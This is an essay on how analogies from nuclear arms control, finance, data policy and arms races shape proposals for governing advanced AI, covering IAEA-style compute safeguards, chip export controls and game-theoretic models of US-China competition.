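# Analogies from finance, markets, law and international relations in AI governance

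## What an analogy does in an argument about policy

People who propose rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from an older case whose rules they already know. AI governance, the laws, standards and institutions that steer how organisations build and use AI, is a young field, and the largest harms that its scholars worry about have no track record for legislators to learn from. Nuclear inspection, arms control, bank supervision, the self-regulation of stockbrokers, insurance, company law and the electricity supply have served as models. An analogy of this kind applies conclusions from a known case to a less known one because the two seem to share a structure.

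Different analogies can suggest different policies for the same company. Consider one that trains large AI models and sells access to them. If it is like the operator of a nuclear reactor, it should need a licence before it switches anything on, and inspectors should account for its dangerous material. If it is like a bank, it should hold capital to absorb losses and let supervisors inspect its accounts, since its failure could drag down other firms. If it is like a stockbroker, it should join an industry body that writes binding rules and punishes members who break them. In the US, a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), does this for broker-dealers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the company is like an electricity supplier, the state should perhaps regulate its prices and its duty to serve customers, and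 leave the safety of products that use its models to the firms that make them, as with electrical appliances.

According to an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation, officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued in 1965 over whether Vietnam was "more like Munich", which called for escalation, or "more like Korea", a quagmire to avoid. The essay concludes that both comparisons misled them, in different ways.

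### Surface features and causal relations

*Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), gives an influential account of how people understand analogies. An analogy links a familiar domain, here called the source, to one that needs explaining, the target. In "the atom is like the solar system", the listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then carries statements about the sun and planets over to the nucleus and electrons.

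An analogy carries over only some statements about its source, and Gentner sorts statements by their form. An attribute concerns one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)]. Her rules are to discard attributes, to try to keep relations, and to prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. The last rule, which she calls the systematicity principle, explains why people comparing the solar system to an atom carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than a planet but not the fact that it is hotter, even though the two relations have the same form. Mass, unlike temperature, belongs to a system with force, distance and orbit, in which a change to one changes the others.

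Counting shared features would therefore be a poor way to judge an analogy. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but Gentner remarks that this does not strengthen the analogy. A pair that shares attributes and little else is a "mere appearance" match.

"Nuclear weapons are dangerous and so is advanced AI" states a shared attribute, DANGEROUS(x), which asbestos also has. That attribute may justify having some rule, but it gives no reason to prefer inspection to a tax. The argument for inspection rests on a causal chain. A bomb needs special material that is scarce and hard to make, and the scarcity lets inspectors account for it. A state that diverts some of the material therefore has reason to fear detection, and that fear deters diversion. Anyone who recommends the same arrangement for AI has to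 find a counterpart in AI for each part of the chain. The usual candidate for the material is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic.

Errors can enter when people match the parts of the source to the target. If the source contains a link that the target seems to lack, people infer that the target has it too. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) stresses that these "candidate inferences" are not guaranteed to be true. They must fit the structure of the comparison and be consistent with what is already known about the target, and they should be relevant to any goal the reasoning serves. Comparison also draws attention to differences between things that play the same role. Uranium is denser than silicon, but that doesn't matter for inspection. However, a thief can copy a trained model and leave the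 original in place, which is impossible with uranium, and this affects what an inspector's count would prove. A difference that changes the policy conclusion in this way is a mismatch.

We have some reason to distrust the analogies that come to mind first. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked people to find a persuasive analogy for scenarios built on the plots of films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low but the underlying plot still matched. Film plots differ from legislation, and people with expertise in a field get better at recalling cases by their structure. But if the finding carries over even partly, an analogy may dominate a policy debate because its source resembles AI on the surface, without anyone having examined whether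 the causes are similar.

### The system, the industry and the institution

An analogy about AI can describe the AI system (a model is like a weapon, or like a very good autocomplete), the industry that builds it (developers are like banks), or the institution that should govern it (the world needs an inspection agency like the one for nuclear material). Evidence for one kind of analogy is seldom evidence for the others. Someone could think bank-style supervision suits AI developers while rejecting the idea that a model resembles a loan.

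Proposals for institutions tend to blur the three, and "an IAEA for AI" is the clearest example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), signed by three OpenAI leaders, proposed "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. Any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as compute would be subject to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects well below the threshold would not need licences or audits.

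This is a proposal about an institution, but it works only if three things are true of the technology: the gravest danger lies above some threshold, compute is a fair sign of who has crossed it, and outsiders can see the compute. OpenAI made the last claim openly, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way". In the same text, it wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that the number of builders is rising fast. OpenAI used those two trends to argue that the technology would be hard to stop, but they would also make it harder to track.

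Critics of an AI counterpart to the IAEA also argue about what it would have to govern. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, judged such a body unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, as Lenta.ru reported in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). *Peril of analogies*, from Air Street Press, a publisher tied to a venture capital investor, argues that the nuclear comparison misdescribes the AI industry because private firms developed the technology in a highly decentralised way. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), calls comparisons with bodies such as the IAEA "reflected analogies", because people who use an institution as a model also make tacit claims about its subject matter.

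How much this matters depends on how specific the recommendation is. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Both precedents can support the claim that cooperation is possible, but they can't jointly guide the design of an institution. A warhead sits under guard where a state put it, while a virus copies itself across borders, so the two call for quite different agencies.

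Analogies to domestic institutions raise the same difficulty. "A Food and Drug Administration for AI" implies that the state examines and approves applications, as the Rockefeller Foundation's essay points out, while "a Motion Picture Association of America for AI", after the film industry's trade body, implies self-regulation. The essay objects to both because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a distinct industry or a set of products. Like electricity, such a technology spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving.

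### Five stages and fifty-five comparisons

Maas's review is the broadest survey of how analogies and metaphors affect policy, and it finds that their influence begins long before laws are drafted. Metaphors can shape what gets invented. Calling the electric vehicle a "computer on wheels" reportedly helped to keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1, while Soviet philosophers rejected the likeness between man and machine, which steered research away from "thinking machines". Metaphors also influence which scholars study a technology's effects, as when the likeness between software code and legal text drew lawyers to study code. They help to set the regulatory agenda too. Campaigners who emphasized the injuries from blinding lasers and landmines had more success than those who later warned of "killer robots".

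The remaining two stages lie inside government. In the first, officials work out a policy, and the way AI is framed makes some tools look natural. If AI is a "product", product-safety law seems to fit, though it misses risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that aren't consumer harms. Experiments suggest that framing shifts people's policy preferences but doesn't wholly determine them. The last stage is legislation and court cases. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison holds, training might be lawful.

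Maas then lists 55 comparisons under five themes.

| Theme | What the comparison describes | Examples | What one of them brings forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Black box, organism, software | Black box: opacity and missing accountability |
| Operation | How AI works | Agent, evolutionary process, autocomplete | Agent: whether it serves the person it acts for |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Tool, animal, legal person | Tool: reliability and engineering |
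| Function | How people use AI | Weapon, adviser, electricity | Weapon: proliferation and the laws of war |
| Impact | Unintended effects | Pollutant, black swan | Black swan: preparation for rare disasters |

Some of the analogies on the list contradict one another. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives the examples of "black box", which implies that nobody can understand how the system works, and "organism", which implies that patient study could explain it. The list also includes ordinary terms from the field, such as "frontier". Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time and the few firms that develop them, but "frontier" also suggests wild country with opportunity and little law.

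Nearly all 55 describe the system, its uses or its effects, and none is a bank, broker or insurer. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a 2025 overview of research on the subject, likewise found that economic metaphors such as the "AI bubble" had been little studied. Researchers have paid the least attention to the comparisons that come with the most detailed rules.

Maas advises asking what each frame hides and what other frames one could have chosen. He worries most about frames that get written into legal definitions. In the 1990s, US export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" and treated a fast-moving technology as far too static. His warning is relevant to AI because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already depends on compute thresholds in law, although the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not.

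### Data as oil, sunlight, utility or labour

The long-running debate over data, one of Maas's cases from internet policy, shows how an analogy can shape policy. If data is oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, and people overlook how the firm got it. If it is sunlight, everyone should share it. If it is a public utility, it needs public investment and new bodies, such as data trusts, to manage access. If it is labour, the people who generate it have a claim to ownership and pay.

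The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?* (2020) found three of these ideas in use: extraction and ownership in America, state-directed pooling in China, and shared infrastructure in Europe. It also explained why the argument persists. Data is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, but encryption can exclude people. Data therefore behaves like a private good, a public good or something in between, depending on how access is restricted.

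The comparisons of data to oil and to sunlight fail for different reasons. Oil trades at a market price because one barrel is much like another, but data sets differ. BBC's *Data is not the new oil* adds that oil is finite while data is super-abundant, so we should worry more about what firms do with data than about where to find it. Sunlight is free, but good data is expensive to produce, and privacy law limits what anyone may share.

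The labour comparison comes with the most developed proposal. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argues that treating data as the company's capital weakens users' incentives and distributes the gains unequally, and that treating it at least partly as labour could restore a working market. Bot Populi's *Why metaphors for data matter* replies that pay would follow existing class lines, because advertisers value some people's attention more than others', and that friendships and hobbies would be given a price. The Economist raises what may be a harder problem. A social network has little reason to buy one person's data if it can predict that person well from everyone else's, so the wage would be low even if the claim to it were just.

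### The economic terms underneath

That last problem is an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. In this case, my neighbour's disclosure reveals something about me. Gentner distinguishes an analogy ("the atom is like the solar system") from an abstraction ("the atom is a central force system"), which states only the relations, without irrelevant details such as the sun's colour. Economists' terms like "externality" serve as abstractions in AI policy. They name the relation that an AI developer supposedly shares with a bank or a reactor, so an argument that uses them can sometimes omit the comparison.

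If an AI model helps a swindler and the victim bears the loss, the model's developer has created an externality. A developer that weighs only its own costs will spend too little on prevention, which is an argument for liability, a tax or a safety standard. Information asymmetry is a separate problem, in which one party knows more than another about something that matters to both. A developer has seen its internal test results, while its customers and regulators see only what it chooses or has to show them. Disclosure rules and audits address that gap, but they do not make the developer pay for anyone's loss.

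Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. A bank that expects a rescue lends more freely. Unlike an externality, moral hazard arises because the protection itself changes behaviour, so a government can create the problem by promising help.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Comparing AI to nuclear technology often raises this suspicion. Making Science Public (2024) quotes the view that regulation on the nuclear pattern would not stop anyone from building powerful AI, but "will protect tech companies from competition". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Fixed costs make that difficult even if the regulator is honest, because an audit that a frontier developer can easily afford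 could consume a start-up's budget for the year.

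## AI as nuclear technology: international control and inspection

OpenAI's 2023 call for "something like an IAEA" was one of several. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent agency for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also suggested an AI counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

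The first argument for comparing AI to nuclear technology is that both are dual-use. Fission can generate electricity or destroy cities, and nuclear planners in the 1940s rejected a simple ban because it would have meant giving up the benefits. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how this led them to propose international control instead. The same reasoning applies to AI if some future system could do damage on a comparable scale. It would then be reckless to wait for accidents to show what rules are needed, and no country could protect itself by regulating only its own developers.

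Regulators also need something they can control, and the chips that train frontier models are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments could regulate AI through these chips. Outsiders can detect large training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips. Officials can measure computing power and verify the figure. And very few firms can make the chips. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricated 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them (O'Keefe, *Chips for Peace*, 2024).

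In the 1940s, great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the only government with the atomic bomb considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this as rare. The attempt failed, for reasons relevant to AI.

### The plans of 1946

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection would not be enough. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed international ownership. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would run all mining and refining of fissionable material and have a monopoly on "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military applications. States could operate power plants on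 "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into a weapon. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no side would be left with nothing if the scheme collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen partly because Congress would accept him, presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June. He told the delegates they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Baruch Plan returned mining and refining to private industry. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. It required a survey of Soviet resources as the first step and let the United States keep its bombs until the end.

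Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. The veto would stay. That December, ten delegations voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined". One obstacle was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining assets were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Transparency also conflicted with security, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. And neither leadership much wanted a deal. Stalin had committed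 himself to building a weapon, while many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years after the war, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked high-grade uranium, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

On this reading, better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, because only very different political circumstances could have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. They therefore put more weight on how the parties behaved than on the outcome.

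Two of the obstacles to an AI agreement would exist even if chips were nothing like uranium. Any deal between the US and China to open data centres to inspection would need a first step, which would favour one of them. Inspectors with enough access to learn what a cluster of chips has been computing may also see trade secrets or the model itself.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The arrangement that lasted was less ambitious. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that already had weapons keep them for the time being and undertake to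 negotiate towards disarmament. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the NPT and its regional counterparts bind all but ten countries to do without nuclear weapons. The ten are the five recognised weapon states and five that have joined no such treaty.

Safeguards begin with a declaration. Each state tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the books of each facility against what they can measure:

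material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If inspectors find 109 kg, the missing kilogram may have been stolen, but it may also be stuck in pipes or reflect measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore judges how much missing material would matter by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

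Inspectors also verify the layout of plants, apply seals and install cameras. To find sites that a state has not declared, they rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot force a state to comply. If its board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it refers the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The nuclear inspection system has worked fairly well, with one important failure. Its designers concentrated on declared facilities, and inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection. States then agreed on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspect site. Baker finds no known major failure where it applies, but this evidence is limited, because there were at most a few known attempts to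 cheat and any undetected violations would not be counted. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, oppose copying the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards for AI, but call them extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq.

### Chips in place of uranium

Each of these steps has a proposed or plausible counterpart in AI. Chips correspond to fissile material, training runs to enrichment, and trained models to the product that a state might misuse.

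| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States report nuclear material and its location | Developers and cloud providers report large training runs; an international registry lists chips |
| Accounting | Inspectors compare the books with measured stocks | Inspectors compare the registry with the chips in data centres |
| Threshold | Significant quantity | An amount of training compute |
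| Inspection | Measurements, seals, cameras | Site visits, and mechanisms on chips that verify how owners use them |
| Hidden sites | Intelligence tips and visits to suspect sites | Sales records, power consumption, intelligence tips |
| Referral | Report to the Security Council | Report to member states, which can cut off the supply of chips |

The comparison is weakest on accounting. Plutonium diverted to a bomb is missing from the plant, but chips are still in their racks after a training run. An inspector could count every chip in a data centre, find none missing, and still not know whether the owner had used them to train a translation tool or a system that breaks into computer networks. In this respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself. Counting them shows how much someone could train, but inspectors need a record of use to learn what that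 person did train.

Baker proposes building the means of verification into the chips. He cites research by Shavit suggesting that this may be feasible without exposing the developer's data. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where they should be and that nobody had tampered with them, and the chips would supply evidence about the training done on them. For example, states might verify compliance with a rule that developers must stop training a large model once its offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an agreed benchmark.

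Baker then compares the likely resistance with what states have accepted before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the US and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculations, direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards, provided the rules covered only compute-intensive work in data centres. Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. This would be hard to achieve, because someone must first develop secure, affordable methods for checking the chips, and states must set up a limited system early so that they can strengthen it later. He also concedes that states are likely to tolerate less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least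 while AI security remains a low priority.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and the paper finds no equivalent method for detecting that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Research on interpretability, which tries to translate the workings of a neural network into concepts people can understand, has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This is compatible with Baker's position, because his inspectors could verify that a developer had obeyed a rule about compute or benchmark scores without knowing whether the model was dangerous. Nuclear inspectors don't measure danger either, but they already know from physics what plutonium can do.

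The amount of plutonium that a bomb needs depends on physics and weapon design, so the agency can keep the same threshold for decades. Better algorithms, however, let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so Baker recommends that any compute threshold be open to revision. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models may be dangerous despite needing little compute.

A trained model is a file of weights, the numerical values it learned in training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel for the release of model weights, and that they expect chips to be harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive. They therefore borrow the logic of controlling an input and drop most of the rest of the comparison. That seems right to me on engineering grounds, though it limits what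 inspection can achieve. Controlling chips affects who can train the next frontier model, but it does much less about a model that has already leaked, because running a copy takes far less hardware than training the original.

Another mismatch is that the NPT makes safeguards compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised weapon states decide for themselves what to open to inspectors. An AI agency that copied the NPT would inspect every country except those with the most capable systems, which is the reverse of what OpenAI proposed. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer precedents for inspection between leading AI countries. Each side reported the number, type and location of its weapons and sent inspectors to the other's sites. These inspections first covered intermediate-range missiles and later long-range ones.

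### A bargain over chips

O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, draws more on the bargain behind the NPT than on its inspections. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and act together to stop non-members from undercutting these two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate states for the cost of regulation, while export controls on chips and cloud computing would keep non-members from profiting from lax regulation. The US and its allies control most of the supply chain, and O'Keefe compares their power to exclude others with the role of highly enriched uranium in nuclear control.

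National governments would write and enforce the rules, following standards that a central organisation negotiates. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would review one another, and a state that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. Penalties would not go through the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto one against itself.

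The US has already tried something that resembles the exclusion without the bargain. In its last days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which covered sales of the most powerful chips and storage of advanced model weights in every country. The rule divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule and replace it with something simpler.

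O'Keefe identifies several difficulties. Chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody knows whether states can monitor AI at a cost they would accept. A country could also take the chips and model weights it receives as shared benefits and then leave the agreement. The consultants of 1946 faced a similar problem and relied on denatured fuel, a technical fix that did not exist. A plan to share AI hardware that its recipients cannot misuse would likewise depend on safeguards that engineers have not yet shown can withstand a determined state.

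### Why critics reject the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which supplies material for energy to some countries and withholds it from others that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Kahn and Horowitz argue that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for the best hardware. Controlling frontier models also won't control most business, military and criminal uses of AI if open models that trail the frontier are good enough for them.

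This is a strong argument against locking up the technology permanently, but a weaker one against doing so temporarily, since Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls delay competitors. The disagreement is then about how long the delay lasts and what governments do with it. The nuclear record is discouraging, because the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and states strengthened its powers to find hidden sites only after Iraq had shown they were inadequate. If an institution for AI developed at that pace, the advantage that made it possible could easily be gone before it was effective.

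They also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary value, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance, at least short of some decisive breakthrough. If so, AI has no natural equivalent of the significant quantity, and any threshold will look arbitrary to whoever falls just above it. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra warheads add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. The leading states would therefore have less reason to agree on a ceiling.

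Afina and Lewis argue that AI is harder to detect than nuclear weapons material, which leaves unique signatures that let inspectors expose a secret programme from tiny traces. AI is software, which Afina and Lewis consider difficult or impossible to contain, especially when developers release it openly. Backovsky and Bryson reply in *Going Nuclear?* that all computation is physical. It takes space, energy and equipment, and the infrastructure needs protection much as a nuclear plant does. Their reply holds for training a frontier model, which requires a large data centre, but Afina and Lewis's objection still applies once the trained model has been copied as a file.

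Zaidi and Dafoe observe that governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies lead the development of AI and will push the science forward whatever governments do. But private ownership is a less serious obstacle to international control than it first appears, because the IAEA audits private installations as well as public ones. O'Keefe even thinks that Chips for Peace would work best if private firms did most frontier development, because states may find it harder to regulate their own projects than someone else's. The more likely problem is that governments will treat these firms as national champions and regulate them leniently.

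AI's many uses matter mainly because they make control more disruptive. Kahn and Horowitz point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has applications across the economy. Backovsky and Bryson answer that the IAEA also deals with medicine, agriculture and law enforcement. That is true, but a shortage of medical isotopes would disrupt far fewer businesses than a shortage of chips. Sastry and colleagues accept the problem and would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing. Whether that is enough depends on how much dangerous work can be done with the exempt computing.

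The remaining objection is political. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. In June 2023, he wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and Afina and Lewis wrote the same month that they had found no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk. Unlike the point about copying software, this objection depends on evidence and opinion, which can change.

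### How states drew the nuclear line

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich argues that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to several leading figures of the period as AI does to officials now. She disputes both that everyone could see the danger and that everyone could tell a reactor from a bomb, which critics sometimes assume made the nuclear case easy. These leading figures thought that they could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so she finds it too simple to suppose that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop it. Eisenhower's proposal was also a way to legitimise nuclear development, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new world order.

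The boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses was no clearer for nuclear technology than it is for AI. Most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where it lay, and states settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. They chose instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. This history weakens the claim that AI is ungovernable because its civilian and military uses overlap. However, negotiators could argue about how far a country might enrich uranium because inspectors could measure the enrichment, whereas for AI they would have to agree on the measure as well as the limit.

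Hatz offers a different defence. She reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, on subjects ranging from the early years of the bomb to domestic safety regulation, and found that much of their value did not depend on a close resemblance. Scholars take concepts from nuclear history, such as theories of deterrence and stability, and adapt them to competition over AI. They also find warnings in it. One work concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Another, by Toby Ord, observes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and infers that developers can't count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. Nuclear history also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss.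 Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's idea of international control and also propose an "NPT+", which would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms of use and shared benefits.

On this account, even the differences can be useful, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz's review has a selection effect, because she looked for works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, and their authors presumably thought it worth using. Her three functions also support something more modest than the proposal that made the comparison famous. She reports that most analyses of the IAEA as a model for an AI agency stress its limitations, and that many recommend combining functions from several institutions rather than copying any single one.

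## AI as an arms race: competition and deterrence between states

An inspection agency can check whether states are keeping an agreement, but the states must first want one. Many American officials and AI executives doubt that the United States and China want one, and describe the two countries as racing. "Whoever wins SI wins," President Trump told reporters in November 2026, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). "SI", short for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the US was ahead and had to stay ahead.

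The case for seeing AI as an arms race starts with how much the winner could gain. Even a short lead might matter, according to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, because AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If each generation speeds up the next, a country a few months ahead could pull away, and its rival might find its cyber defences obsolete before it could respond. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and people who see AI as a race worry that the country behind would have less time than that to catch up.

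Semafor summarised an earlier essay in which Amodei warned that autocratic states could use powerful AI for repression, and argued that democracies must outpace them while moving carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. On this view, the technology will exist even if a democracy declines to build it, so abstaining only changes who has it first.

States also have little trust in each other. A promise to slow down is easy to make, and a government that believed a false one could lose its lead without knowing why. Amodei wants global coordination, but only "to the extent this is possible", and he stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance.

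Someone who accepts the race framing will want to build quickly, deny the rival advanced chips and guard the laboratories against spies. Domestic safety rules become suspect if they slow development, but accepting the framing doesn't require opposing them. Amodei accepts much of it and still asks for regulation.

### The security dilemma

Two states that reason this way can end up in what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a war or an empire, because each can see what the other is building without knowing why.

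Bessent, for example, told CNBC that the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He may be sincere, but a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software, and Beijing cannot protect itself against only the hostile use. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. China's Commerce Ministry then threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Each government could describe its move as defensive.

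The right response to a rival depends on the rival's motives. If China's leaders want dominance, American restraint gives them a chance to pursue it. If they mainly fear American dominance, threats confirm that fear, while restraint might ease it. People who describe AI as a race tend to assume that China's leaders want dominance, without arguing for it.

### Two games that differ by one number

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose two states each choose to develop AI carefully or fast without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's.

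| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is careful, a state gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If its rival goes fast, it gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So each state goes fast whatever it expects its rival to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better communication won't solve it, because a state that knew for certain its rival would be careful would still go fast.

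The remedy is enforcement. A penalty of more than 1 for going fast, applied every time, makes careful development the better choice in both columns. Repetition can do the same work. If the two states play again and again, and either responds to a single betrayal by going fast for ever, then restraint pays as long as each round counts at least half as much as the one before it.[^]

A decisive advantage would remove that second remedy, because the winner of the first round would have no reason to fear another. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about the prize.

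The game changes if a state racing ahead alone might cause a catastrophe that would harm it too, lowering its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Going fast is still better if the rival goes fast, yielding 2 rather than 1. But if the rival is careful, being careful now yields 3 and going fast yields 2.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each state wants to be careful if the other is, but both may go fast if neither trusts the other to be careful.

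If a state puts the chance that its rival is careful at p, being careful is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and going fast is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Careful development is therefore better only when p is above two thirds. A government that puts p at 60% will still race, even though it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

Here the remedy is assurance. A state that can see its rival holding back does not need the threat of punishment to do the same. Reducing the harm from misplaced trust also helps. If early warning let a careful state react in time, raising its payoff against a fast rival from 1 to 1.8, restraint would be worthwhile even if it thought the rival only about 29% likely to hold back.

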